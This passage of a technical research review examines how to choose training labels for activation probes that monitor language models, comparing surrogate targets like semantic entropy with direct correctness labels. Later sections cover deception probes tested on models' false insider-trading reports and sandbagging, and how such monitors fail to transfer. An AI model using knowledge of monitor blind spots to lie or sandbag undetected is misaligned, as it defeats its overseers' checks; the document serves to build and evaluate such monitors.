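The reading now refers only to right answers. The extra term is the difference in how often the monitor flags wrong and right answers with the same surrogate value, averaged over the surrogate values found among wrong answers.

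Suppose the monitor in the example flags 25% of confident wrong answers, rather than 15%. With a link of 0.70, this raises the difference in flag rates only from 0.42 to 0.44, because few wrong answers are confident. If a shift then leaves the model uncertain about 20% of its wrong answers and still 10% of its right ones, the product falls to 0.06, but the extra term rises to 0.08, for a total of 0.14. The extra term can also be negative, if the monitor flags right answers more often than wrong ones with the same uncertainty.

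This term matters most when the surrogate is an instruction to lie. If a deployed model lies without being instructed to, S is absent from every answer, so the link and the product are both zero. Any ability to detect those lies has to come from the extra term. A developer who trains on instructions is therefore relying on the probe to learn something about lying itself. Training on uncertainty can produce a useful monitor even if the probe detects only uncertainty.

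### Experiments and theory on intermediate variables

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied the same choice for bird identification in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained some models to identify a bird's species directly from a photograph, and others to predict 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and then choose the species from those predictions alone. To create a shift between training and test, they cut the birds out and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own type of background in training, and the test reshuffled the pairings.

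| Photographs | Error of direct model | Error of models using attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 19.9–24.3% |
| Reshuffled backgrounds | 62.7% | 48.2–49.6% |

As in the invented example, the direct model was better under ordinary conditions and worse after the shift. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so in training each attribute appeared against many backgrounds, and the background was less useful for detecting it. Koh and colleagues say they would not expect an arbitrary set of attributes to help. The experiment also favoured the indirect route because a robin has the same wings on any background, so the link between attributes and species could not change. In a language model, a shift in the prompt could change the link between the indirect target and the outcome.

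*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) lists three ways concept bottleneck models can fail. They can predict the attributes incorrectly, the mapping from attributes to label can stop working, or the attributes can leave out something the label depends on. The first failure corresponds to a poor reading in the product formula, and the other two correspond to a weak or unstable link.

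An intermediate variable can sometimes make prediction possible where training directly on the outcome isn't guaranteed to work. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Learning Using Privileged Information* (Breitholtz, Matsson and Johansson, 2023) gives the example of two hospitals with different X-ray machines. No image from the first hospital looks exactly like one from the second, but the small region that shows the disease may look much the same. Researchers can use images from the second hospital to learn to find that region, use records from the first to learn to diagnose it, and combine the two steps. This works if the region contains everything in the image that bears on the diagnosis, if the same region would get the same diagnosis at both hospitals, and if the first hospital has seen every type of region that occurs at the second.

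Their proof also splits the error in two. For squared error,

error after the shift ≤ 2 × (error in predicting the outcome from the true intermediate variable) + 2L² × (error in reading the intermediate variable),

where L limits how sharply the predicted outcome can change as the intermediate variable changes. Both errors on the right are those after the shift, so the method needs surrogate labels from the new conditions, but no outcome labels. That suits a surrogate such as uncertainty, because a developer can measure it by sampling the model's answers after the shift, even if nobody knows which answers are right.

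However, the link can change even when the relationship between surrogate and outcome is stable. Suppose that 80% of uncertain answers and 10% of confident ones are wrong, both before and after a shift. If the model is uncertain about half of its answers, the link is 0.71. If the shift makes it uncertain about only 5% of them, the link falls to 0.28, because 70% of the errors are now confident answers. Uncertain answers are still wrong as often as before, but a monitor that detects uncertainty will miss most errors.

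A developer can also use both kinds of label. In *In-N-Out*, Xie, Kumar and colleagues (2020) studied tasks such as identifying crops from satellite images, where extra information like climate data is easy to obtain. Adding this information to the model's inputs helped under training conditions but could hurt when conditions changed. It worked better to train the model to predict this information first, and then train it on the outcome labels. For linear models, they proved that this two-step method has an average error no higher than direct training after any shift in the inputs, if the extra information and the outcome depend on the same few features of the input. In their experiments, the gains depended on including unlabelled examples from the new conditions in the first step. The developer of a monitor could similarly use surrogate labels to find a small set of promising directions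 in activation space, then use outcome labels to fit a probe restricted to those directions.

### Four possible reasons for an advantage

A linear probe is a set of weights, whichever labels it was trained on. With enough accurate outcome labels from the conditions where the probe will be used, direct training could therefore find weights at least as good as those of any surrogate-trained probe. If a surrogate-trained probe transfers better, the available outcome labels must be too few, too noisy or drawn from too narrow a range of conditions.

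*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) found that probes trained on semantic entropy transferred better to new question sets than probes trained on correctness. Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over distinct meanings. The paper suggests that entropy may be easier to read from activations because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world. In support, it reports that probes predicted entropy labels with a higher AUROC than correctness labels on familiar types of question.

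That comparison shows that the probe reads its target well in training, but transfer depends on how well it does so after the shift. One of the question sets contained many yes-or-no questions, which allow few distinct meanings and so tend to have low entropy. A probe could get a high AUROC on that set just by recognising yes-or-no questions. Better evidence would be a probe that still separates uncertain from confident answers after a shift, within each type of question. If the indirect target transfers better because it is easier to read, a direct probe trained on more varied correctness labels should eventually do as well, because it would learn to use uncertainty if nothing else predicted errors reliably. It might need many more examples, though.

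Noise in the outcome labels may also explain why an indirect target can transfer better. Hopkins and colleagues found substantial noise in their lie-detection labels. But if the mistakes are random and depend only on the true outcome, the result of Charoenphakdee and colleagues implies that they shrink every probe's measured difference by the same factor. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers and 10% of each mislabelled, the factor is 0.8, so a difference of 0.60 is measured as 0.48. The best probe still ranks first, but identifying it takes more data. This guarantee doesn't cover the logistic loss that most probes use, and in Charoenphakdee and colleagues' experiments, losses that meet its conditions did significantly better on mislabelled data.

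A cleaner surrogate can help considerably when data are limited. For a simple linear model with d inputs and k attributes, Koh and colleagues show that as the training set grows,

(excess error of indirect model) / (excess error of direct model) ≤ [(k/d) σ_T² + σ_S²] / (σ_T² + σ_S²),

where σ_T² and σ_S² are the variances of the noise in the outcome and the attributes. With 10 attributes, 1,000 inputs and a tenth as much noise in the attributes as in the outcome, the bound is 0.10. With equal noise it is about 0.5. The formula assumes that the attributes contain everything in the input that matters for the outcome, so it leaves out the main danger of a surrogate.

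To test whether label noise explains the surrogate's advantage, a developer could have people correct the outcome labels and then retrain the direct probe. If the retrained probe transfers as well as the surrogate-trained one, the surrogate was only compensating for bad labels. Collecting more varied labels from the same faulty judge would not fix its systematic mistakes.

Direct probes may also learn cues specific to their training data. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe might detect subjects on which the model usually does well or badly, and such a probe would be little use on other subjects. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, provide evidence of a similar problem in deception probes. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's honest and deceptive answers in role-play scenarios, then tested them on other kinds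 of deception, including false reports about insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

Yoo and Skapars also split the training activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They searched the top 100 for a small set on which a probe trained on the role-play data would transfer well. The search used labels from the test domain, so it indicates what is possible rather than what a developer could expect. In another version, they gave a language model only training examples, and it picked 19 components that seemed to represent a general contrast between honesty and deception.

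| Test | AUROC with all activations | Components chosen using test-domain labels | Components chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. The training data could therefore support a much better probe, but ordinary fitting gave the most weight to the wrong directions. Although the study covers only one model and one training set, it shows that a developer can sometimes reduce reliance on narrow cues without a surrogate. More varied direct labels should also work well here, because a cue that predicts errors in one dataset may not predict them in another. If a direct probe trained on several datasets matches the surrogate-trained one, narrow cues probably explain the surrogate's advantage.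 A surrogate-trained probe can also rely on narrow cues, as the results on yes-or-no questions show.

Surrogate labels may simply be easier to collect in large numbers. Semantic entropy requires several sampled answers to each question but no answer key, so a developer can compute it for almost any set of questions. *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models* (Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues, 2021) studies a related approach, training on measurements taken between the time of a prediction and the outcome. It proves that this makes better use of limited data in certain linear systems, and reports that the benefit on real data was greatest when examples were scarce. In the X-ray part of their study, Koh and colleagues used attributes to match the direct model's accuracy with about a quarter of the training data.

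A developer can test this reason by giving both probes the same questions and the same number of labels. If the surrogate's advantage disappears, it came from quantity. Kossen and colleagues drew both kinds of label from the same public question sets, so quantity probably doesn't explain their result. Direct labels would do as well if the developer could afford enough of them, but after a shift they may not be available at all. The supply of labels from new conditions is therefore the most durable argument for a surrogate, because cleaning up the direct labels or training on more datasets may remove the other advantages but can't supply answers that nobody knows.

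### Combining several surrogates

A monitor trained to detect uncertainty misses misconceptions the model holds confidently, so a developer might add another surrogate, such as whether a second model disagrees. The developer then has to decide how much weight to give each.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, address this problem for economic and medical experiments whose outcomes take years to appear. Their method uses two datasets. The past data contain surrogates S, background characteristics X and the outcome Y, but not the treatment. The experiment contains the treatment, S and X, but not the outcome. Researchers use the past data to estimate the surrogate index,

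μ(s, x) = E(Y | S = s, X = x),

which is the average outcome for people with given surrogates and characteristics. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated and control groups. If the index is linear and the treatment random, the estimated effect on the outcome is

γ₁ × (effect on S₁) + γ₂ × (effect on S₂) + …,

where γ₁ is the weight of surrogate S₁ in the past data. Each term is a product of two steps, as in the formula for monitors.

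The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same X, the treatment is as good as random.
- Surrogacy: given S and X, the outcome is independent of the treatment, as in the Prentice criteria.
- Comparability: the outcome depends on S and X in the same way in both datasets.

Researchers cannot test these assumptions, even by combining the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome. Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with online adverts. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked on them probably tended to buy the product. A clickbait advert would attract clicks without creating any interest in buying, so using clicks to predict its sales would overestimate them. Adding time spent on the seller's website as another surrogate would probably reduce this error.

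A Californian job-training programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. Using only the first six quarters of results, a surrogate index built from three other sites predicted 6.1 points. The average effect over those six quarters was 11.7 points, higher than the nine-year average because the benefit later faded. The researchers used the full data to check the index's assumptions. They found no sign that surrogacy failed at six quarters, but comparability did fail (t = −3.0), so the close match may be partly luck. Without the surrogacy assumption, the data were compatible with any effect between −18.6 and 12.4 points.

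A developer could adapt this method to produce training labels, although that is an extrapolation. They would fit an index on questions with known answers, then use its predicted probability of error as the label for questions asked after a shift. Comparability would mean that answers with the same surrogate values are as likely to be wrong after the shift as before it.

Surrogacy can fail even if a treatment's whole effect passes through the surrogates. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an unmeasured cause of both the surrogates and the outcome can make the surrogate index overestimate the effect. If the surrogate is a language model's uncertainty and the outcome is its errors, question difficulty could be such a cause, since hard questions lead to both. If a prompt made the model less uncertain without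 making the questions easier, the index would predict too few errors.

Companies that run many experiments can also use past ones to learn how short-term effects relate to long-term effects, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls experiment-based surrogacy. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) shows that this relaxes the assumptions of surrogacy and comparability, but it requires at least as many past experiments as there are short-term measurements, and usually far more. For a monitor, each earlier shift with outcome labels would count as one experiment.

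Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, object that regulators generally won't accept a trial endpoint that depends on patients' characteristics before treatment, as the surrogate index does. They look instead for a plug-in surrogate f(S), which uses only measurements taken after treatment and can directly replace the outcome in a trial. They choose f to minimise

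E[(τ_Y(X) − τ_f(X))²],

where τ_Y(X) and τ_f(X) are the treatment's average effects on the outcome and on f(S) among people with characteristics X. Ordinary regression can choose a bad f because it rewards any measurement that predicts the outcome, including ones that the treatment doesn't affect.

Their most successful method fits a model of the outcome, simulates each person's surrogates with and without treatment, and adjusts f until the predicted effects match. It needs assumptions like those of the surrogate index, and the treatment must also affect the surrogates the same way in the past data and the new trial. Even then, a suitable f may not exist. For example, if a background characteristic changes how much an improvement in the surrogates helps a patient but doesn't affect the surrogates themselves, no function of S can give the right effect for every group.

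In one set of simulations, the true effect averaged 5.67. The method's estimates were off by 0.40 on average, compared with 1.22 for a linear regression on all the surrogates and 2.35 for a linear regression on a single one. The advantage was less clear in real data from a trial of support for premature babies, where the programme raised IQ at age three by 6.47 points. The method's average error was 1.35 points, compared with 1.98 for linear regression, but the intervals overlapped heavily, and every method correctly found a benefit.

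With a language model, a developer can skip the simulation and measure the surrogates on the same question before and after a shift. With outcome labels from several earlier shifts, the developer could look for the combination of surrogates whose changes best track changes in the error rate, rather than the combination that best predicts errors under fixed conditions. As with drugs, the result would still depend on the next shift resembling the earlier ones.

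## Choosing a target for factual error: uncertainty or correctness

Surrogate and direct targets are easiest to compare for factual error. The direct target is correctness, which records whether the model's answer matches a reference answer. The best-studied surrogate is semantic entropy, which measures how widely the model's sampled answers spread over distinct meanings. Probes trained to predict semantic entropy transferred better to new questions than correctness probes in an experiment that trained each probe on a single set of questions. But correctness probes transfer much better after training on several datasets, and semantic entropy can't be used to detect an error that the model repeats in every sample.

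### How to compute semantic entropy

A model that knows the capital of France should answer "Paris" every time somebody asks, while one that is guessing might answer Naples, then Rome, then Berlin. Comparing the answers word for word would overestimate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing.

Kossen and colleagues first sample ten answers to the question. A second language model then compares the answers in pairs, and two answers count as having the same meaning if each implies the other. An answer joins an existing group if it matches an answer already there, and otherwise starts a new group. Finally, the share of answers in each group serves as its probability, p_k, and the semantic entropy is

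H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

Suppose that a model gives ten answers about when a bridge opened. Six mean 1932, three mean 1923 and one means 1930. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30.

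The shares have to be fractions of the ten answers. The formula printed in the paper by Kossen and colleagues divides by the number of groups instead, which must be a misprint, since their text describes the shares correctly. Dividing by three would give "probabilities" of 2, 1 and 0.33, and an entropy of −1.02. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false output, prints the correct divisor.

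Ten answers give only a rough estimate of entropy. If a model gives its main answer 90% of the time, all ten samples will agree in 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰), and the measured entropy will be zero. With five samples, this happens in 59% of cases. The estimate also depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At a low temperature, a model repeats its most likely answer more often. *HACK* (2025), a study of wrong answers that models give with certainty, found more of them at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

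### Testing both targets on unfamiliar questions

Computing semantic entropy requires sampling several answers, which takes five to ten times as much computation as answering once. Kossen and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to estimate it from the model's activations for a single answer, and needed the extra samples only to make the training labels. They compared these probes with otherwise similar ones trained to predict correctness.

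Llama-2 7B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini gave short answers, and Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B answered in full sentences. The questions came from the public datasets TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ Open and BioASQ, the last of which is biomedical. Each kind of probe had 2,000 training examples for short answers and 1,000 for long ones. The researchers labeled short answers as right or wrong by measuring their word overlap with the reference answer, and used GPT-4 to judge long answers.

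They also turned entropy into a two-way label, high or low, so that both probes had the same type of task. They chose the threshold that minimized the total squared distance between each entropy value and its group's average. This threshold depends on the data, so an entropy of 0.90 could count as high in one set of questions and low in another. Splitting the questions into equal halves by entropy worked almost as well.

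When the test questions came from the same set as the training questions, probes trained on the two targets predicted errors about equally well. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of correctness to 0.028 in favour of entropy. On unfamiliar question sets, the entropy probes did better for every model.

| Model | Answers | Lead of entropy probes on unfamiliar sets (AUROC points ± standard error) |
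|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Short | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | Short | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-2 70B | Short | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | Long | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | Long | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

This is good evidence that the surrogate transferred better in these conditions, although sampling ten answers and computing the entropy directly still outperformed both probes. For Llama-2 7B, the lead was particularly large on BioASQ, where yes-or-no questions can distort the scores.

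The paper is inconsistent about which data the probes were trained on. According to the main text, each probe was trained on one question set and tested on the others. According to the captions of two plots, the probes were trained on every set except the test set. The appendix confirms that the results in the table come from probes trained on a single set. This matters because a correctness probe trained on only one set is the most likely to learn cues specific to that set. If the captions are wrong, the experiment never compared entropy with correctness labels drawn from several question sets.

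Kossen and colleagues also checked whether the entropy probe tracks the model's uncertainty or just the type of question. Each TriviaQA question comes with a passage that makes the answer easy to work out, but the researchers normally leave it out. When they included the passages, Llama-2 7B's average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 and its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, even though the probe had been trained without passages.

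The questions were the same, so their subject matter can't explain the change, but simply adding a passage may have caused it. Adding irrelevant passages would have been a useful control for this. The starting accuracy is also puzzling, because another table in the paper lists this model at 64.8% on TriviaQA. At most, the test shows that the probe can still predict the surrogate after one kind of shift. Under the product formula, a monitor also needs the link between uncertainty and error to hold.

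### Errors the model makes confidently

That link fails if the model is confident in a false answer. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may produce that answer in all ten samples, which gives an entropy of zero.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied such errors with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. They trained correctness probes on 11 models and compared some of the probes with methods that use only the model's output. One was self-evaluation, which involves asking the model whether an answer is correct and taking the probability it gives to "yes".

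| Model | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | Self-evaluation | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Entropy was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and Cho and colleagues report that probes trained on entropy labels also failed to do so. Entropy resembles a medical surrogate endpoint that doesn't reflect how the disease harms the patient.

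The size of the gap calls for some caution because the models did not write the answers. The researchers gave each model a question with a ready-made right or wrong answer and read the activations at the last token. This puts entropy at a disadvantage, because each question came with both kinds of answer and a score computed from the question alone would be the same for both. The correctness probe may also have had an easier task than it would in deployment, where it would have to detect the model's own errors. Some of the supplied errors are probably ones the model would never make.

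The entropy values still support the explanation. They averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. One different answer among the five samples would give 0.50, so the models hardly varied their answers.

Confident errors are much less of a problem on ordinary questions. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu et al., 2025) reports that many of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers to TriviaQA questions had high entropy, and it treats the low-entropy ones as outliers. The share of errors that are confident can therefore determine how well an entropy monitor works.

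A shift could change the mix of varied and consistent errors without changing the total number. For example, fine-tuning on a company's outdated manual might replace varied guesses with consistent wrong answers. An entropy monitor would then show lower uncertainty, which would be falsely reassuring.

### Training on several datasets

But correctness probes can transfer very badly to new datasets. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on school science questions (SciQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and claims to fact-check (FEVER). They then trained probes on three of the four datasets at a time and tested them on the fourth.

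| Model | Average AUROC, trained on TruthfulQA only | Average AUROC, trained on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 (three sizes) | 0.50–0.51 | 0.50–0.56 |

Joint training made a large difference for every model except those in the GPT-2 family. The GPT-2 models were the smallest and the only ones without instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests), so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of instruction tuning.

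More examples from TruthfulQA alone would probably not have had the same effect, because the probes trained on it had learned the wrong direction. This was clearest on a fifth dataset, HaluEval, where they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so most of them tended to rate wrong answers as right. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.98 or 0.99, so the information was present in the activations, but the two sets of weights were almost at right angles. Training on a second dataset rules out directions that work only on the first. Cho and colleagues left HaluEval out of the averages in the table, which makes transfer look easier than it was.

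They also restricted the probes to five directions in activation space, chosen for how closely they varied with correctness. Transfer was worse without this restriction. A Qwen2 7B probe trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.50 on SciQ with all 3,584 dimensions and 0.64 with five. As in Yoo and Skapars's work on deception probes, ordinary fitting gave weight to directions that didn't transfer.

Joint training raised AUROC by 11 to 41 points on the instruction-tuned models. In the experiment by Kossen and colleagues, the entropy target led correctness by only 2 to 11 points, and the correctness probes used neither joint training nor a restricted set of directions. The two studies used different models and tasks, and only Kossen and colleagues had the models write their own answers, so the figures are not directly comparable. But they make it plausible that better direct training would remove much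 or all of the surrogate's advantage. A fair test would compare an entropy probe with a jointly trained correctness probe on a model's own answers to unfamiliar questions.

Direct labels may also take less work to collect than they seem to. Within TruthfulQA, a simple classifier for Qwen2 7B reached an AUROC of 0.78 with 25 labelled answers, 0.87 with 100 and 0.91 with 400. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from a hundred labels from each of several varied datasets than from a thousand labels from one.

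The case for joint training still has one gap, because the averages in the table don't show that a probe trained on ordinary questions would recognise misconceptions. TruthfulQA was always among the training sets, so the averages cover only transfer to ordinary questions and claims. A developer needs transfer from ordinary questions to misconceptions to catch the ones that nobody has thought to label.

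### Results on newer models

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, using answers from newer Llama and Qwen models. The table gives average AUROC over eight question-answering datasets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Entropy probe | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
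| Self-evaluation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy from five samples | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The benchmark also covered other tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. Counting question answering as one task, there were eight tasks for each of four models, and the correctness probe beat the entropy probe in 26 of the 32 comparisons. The correctness probe scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on tool use. Every method did poorly on summaries, where no probe scored above 0.68.

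These results favour correctness, but they don't contradict Kossen and colleagues. Li and colleagues trained and tested within each dataset, and training directly on correctness has an advantage when the test data resembles the training data. Their benchmark is therefore useful to a developer who can label answers from the setting where the monitor will run, but it can't show which target transfers better to other settings.

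For Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy probe did far better than the semantic entropy it was trained to predict. The gap was even wider on mathematics, where the probe scored 0.83 and semantic entropy scored 0.51. This may be because entropy from five samples is noisy, and a probe fitted to many questions can average out some of the noise. The probe may also have learned other signs of error, the "extra" term in the product formula. Neither explains why the gap almost disappeared in Llama 3.2 3B, so implementation details may also matter.

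Other studies point in the opposite direction. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that on TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, sampled entropy had an AUROC of 0.88, an entropy probe 0.72, and what appears to be a correctness probe 0.81. On BioASQ and a set of medical questions, the two probes were within three points of each other, which is less than the margin of error. Ji and colleagues also found that an entropy probe did worse than sampled entropy on Llama 3.1 8B. The probe scored 0.67 on TriviaQA, 0.54 on NQ Open and 0.70 on PopQA, while sampled entropy scored 0.79, 0.65 and 0.71.

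Ji and colleagues improved on entropy by adding a measure of how doubtful the answer sounds. Entropy is low for a model that replies "I don't know" every time, even though the model is admitting ignorance. A model that gives widely varying answers and states each one confidently is more dangerous. For Qwen2.5 7B on PopQA, combining the two measures raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.75, and almost all of the gain came from the added measure. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the gain was only half a point. A developer can compute both measures without reference answers, but neither detects an error that the model states confidently and consistently.

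### Labels from the model's own checks

Self-evaluation can also provide training labels. A developer asks the model to check many statements and then trains a probe on its verdicts. The verdicts are pseudo-labels, which an automatic procedure assigns without access to the correct answers.

*Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) presents a method of this kind, IRIS. The model reasons step by step about whether a statement is true, then gives its confidence as a number. IRIS trains a small neural network on the activations from the end of this reasoning, with the number as the label. Since some labels will be wrong, the training gradually mixes in the network's own predictions and penalises the network less for disagreeing with a label.

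Srey and colleagues also trained the same type of network on the same activations with true labels, which isolates the effect of the target. They used Llama 3.1 8B, and the figures are accuracies.

| Dataset | Model's direct verdict | Trained on the model's confidence | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False (mostly simple factual statements) | 87.5% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| HaluEval2 (ChatGPT's answers to hard questions) | 60.8% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
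| HELM (continuations of Wikipedia articles) | 62.1% | 68.4% | 77.8% |

Using the surrogate reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on simple facts, where the model's own verdicts were usually right, and by six and nine points on the two harder datasets. The pseudo-labels therefore worked worst where a monitor would be most useful. The trained network was still more accurate than the model's direct verdicts on all three datasets.

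IRIS lost an average of only 3.1 percentage points when the researchers trained it on one topic and tested it on another. That is encouraging, but they would need to run the same test with true labels to learn whether confidence transfers better than correctness. Also, people or other models wrote the statements, so the result may not hold when a model checks its own answers. The gap in knowledge that caused an error may also make the model's check wrong.

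Cho and colleagues found that self-evaluation performed much worse on TruthfulQA than on other datasets. For Qwen2 7B, self-evaluation reached an AUROC of 0.95 on SciQ, 0.93 on FEVER and 0.93 on CommonsenseQA, close to the correctness classifier's score on each. On TruthfulQA it fell to 0.48, while the classifier scored 0.93. A model that has learned a misconception as fact will tend to rate it as true, and a probe trained on those ratings will learn to do the same.

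Pseudo-labels can come from existing text instead of the model's opinion. MIND, a method published in 2024, cuts off a Wikipedia article, has a model continue it, and marks the continuation as false if the names in it differ from those in the original. This takes little effort, but a sentence often has more than one true continuation. In an example from Srey and colleagues, the model writes that Marie Curie was the first woman to win the Davy Medal. This is true, but MIND labels it as false because the original sentence mentions something else.

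When Srey and colleagues tested MIND, its accuracy was about 70% on held-out data with its own labels but only 51% to 54% on the three datasets in the table. Li and colleagues had much better results, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on question answering. Part of the reason may be that Srey and colleagues read the activations of a model that had not written the text, which MIND was not designed for.

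Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, use a target that falls between uncertainty and correctness. They have a model attempt each question five times, then label whether it can solve the question. One right answer is enough in mathematics, but multiple-choice science questions require three because guesses often succeed. The label needs a reference answer, but it depends less on luck than one based on a single attempt.

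Labels of this kind can go out of date. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B to predict these labels directly, the model kept only about a tenth of its original performance in mathematics, so it could no longer solve many of the questions labeled solvable. Entropy labels have the same problem because they too describe one version of a model. A correctness label for a particular answer remains valid after fine-tuning, though the probe may still need refitting because the activations have changed.

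### Which errors each target can catch

The table shows what to expect from a probe that has learned its target well. The entries are partly inferred because few studies sort errors this way.

| What the model does | Semantic entropy | Self-evaluation | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses, giving a different wrong answer each time | Catches it | Catches it if the model recognises that it was guessing | Catches it if the training data included similar errors |
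| Repeats a misconception | Misses it | Usually misses it | Can catch it, at least if the training data included misconceptions |
| Repeats a wrong answer although it knows the right one | Misses it | May catch it, if checking brings out the right answer | May catch it |
| Gives varied answers that are all acceptable | Raises a false alarm | Usually passes it | Passes it if the labels allow for several right answers |

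The choice depends largely on which labels a developer can get. If the developer has reference answers from several varied datasets, correctness is the better starting point, because of these targets, only correctness can train a probe to detect confident misconceptions. If the only reference answers come from one narrow dataset, entropy is likely to transfer better. Entropy also suits a new subject where the developer has many questions but no answers, as long as most errors there are likely to be guesses. Legal research might qualify if the model tends to invent case names, because those names would probably vary between samples.

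A developer could also use both targets by training one probe on correctness across the available datasets and another on entropy in the new setting, then reviewing answers that either probe flags. This will produce more false alarms than one probe alone, so the pair should be compared with a single probe at the same total false-alarm rate. It would also help to report detection rates separately for errors that vary between samples and confident errors that don't, because an entropy probe can have a good average detection rate on a test set that contains few confident errors.

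Long answers are another reason to collect direct labels. Entropy as computed here gives one score to a whole response, so it doesn't show which of five dates is wrong. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained detectors on labels that mark where each false passage begins and continues. For text written by a small model, SmolLM2, a simple detector found the starting points with an AUROC of 0.90. That score is less impressive than it sounds because only 2.4% of tokens were starting points. Their most precise detector was right in 54% of its alarms but found only 23% of the starting points.

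They also found that another model, even a smaller one, could read the same text and detect these points just as well as the model that wrote it. Kossen and colleagues had suggested that uncertainty is a good target because it is a property of the answering model. If an outside reader can do equally well, at least some of the useful signal must come from the text or from knowledge the two models share. A developer who cannot access a model's activations could then monitor it by running its output through an open model.

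No choice of target will help if the activations contain no sign of the error. If a company replaced its chief executive after the model's training ended, the model may consistently name the old one and confirm that answer when asked to check it. A correctness probe would have little evidence of the error either, because the answer was correct according to all the model's training data. Catching such an error requires an outside source, such as a search engine or an up-to-date database.

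## Choosing a target for lying and deception

A model that lies has the right answer available but gives a different one, so its activations should contain more evidence of a lie than of an honest mistake. But lies are harder to label than factual errors, and the easiest way to collect many of them is to tell a model to lie. Most lie-detection probes are therefore trained on instructed lies or lies from staged situations. Many reach an AUROC of about 0.9 on lies produced in a similar way, then fall to chance or below when the reason for lying changes. Better training examples can fix some of these failures, though no target has yet worked on every kind of lie.

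### Five kinds of label

The table describes the main targets. The last column lists properties that a probe could learn instead of lying.

| Target | How researchers make the examples | What else goes with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of simple statements | Supply true and false statements about cities or translations as the model's replies | How likely the model would be to write the statement |
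| Instruction to be honest or dishonest | Supply the same true fact after each instruction | The instruction itself |
| Role-played deception | Give a character a reason to be truthful or to deceive someone, then label the reply | The character's incentive |
| Truthful and dishonest replies under one prompt | Pair a reply that repeats information from the prompt with one that contradicts it | Whether the reply agrees with the prompt |
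| "Did you lie?" | Tell the model to be honest or to lie, let it answer, then ask whether it lied | The instruction, and sometimes a confession |

A label for whether a statement is true directly targets falsehood but is only a surrogate for lying, because the researchers, rather than the model, wrote the statement. The instruction label is further removed from lying, since all its facts are true and the training data contain no lies. Researchers also leave out the last five tokens of each fact. The probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not the words that would make the statement true or false, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations.

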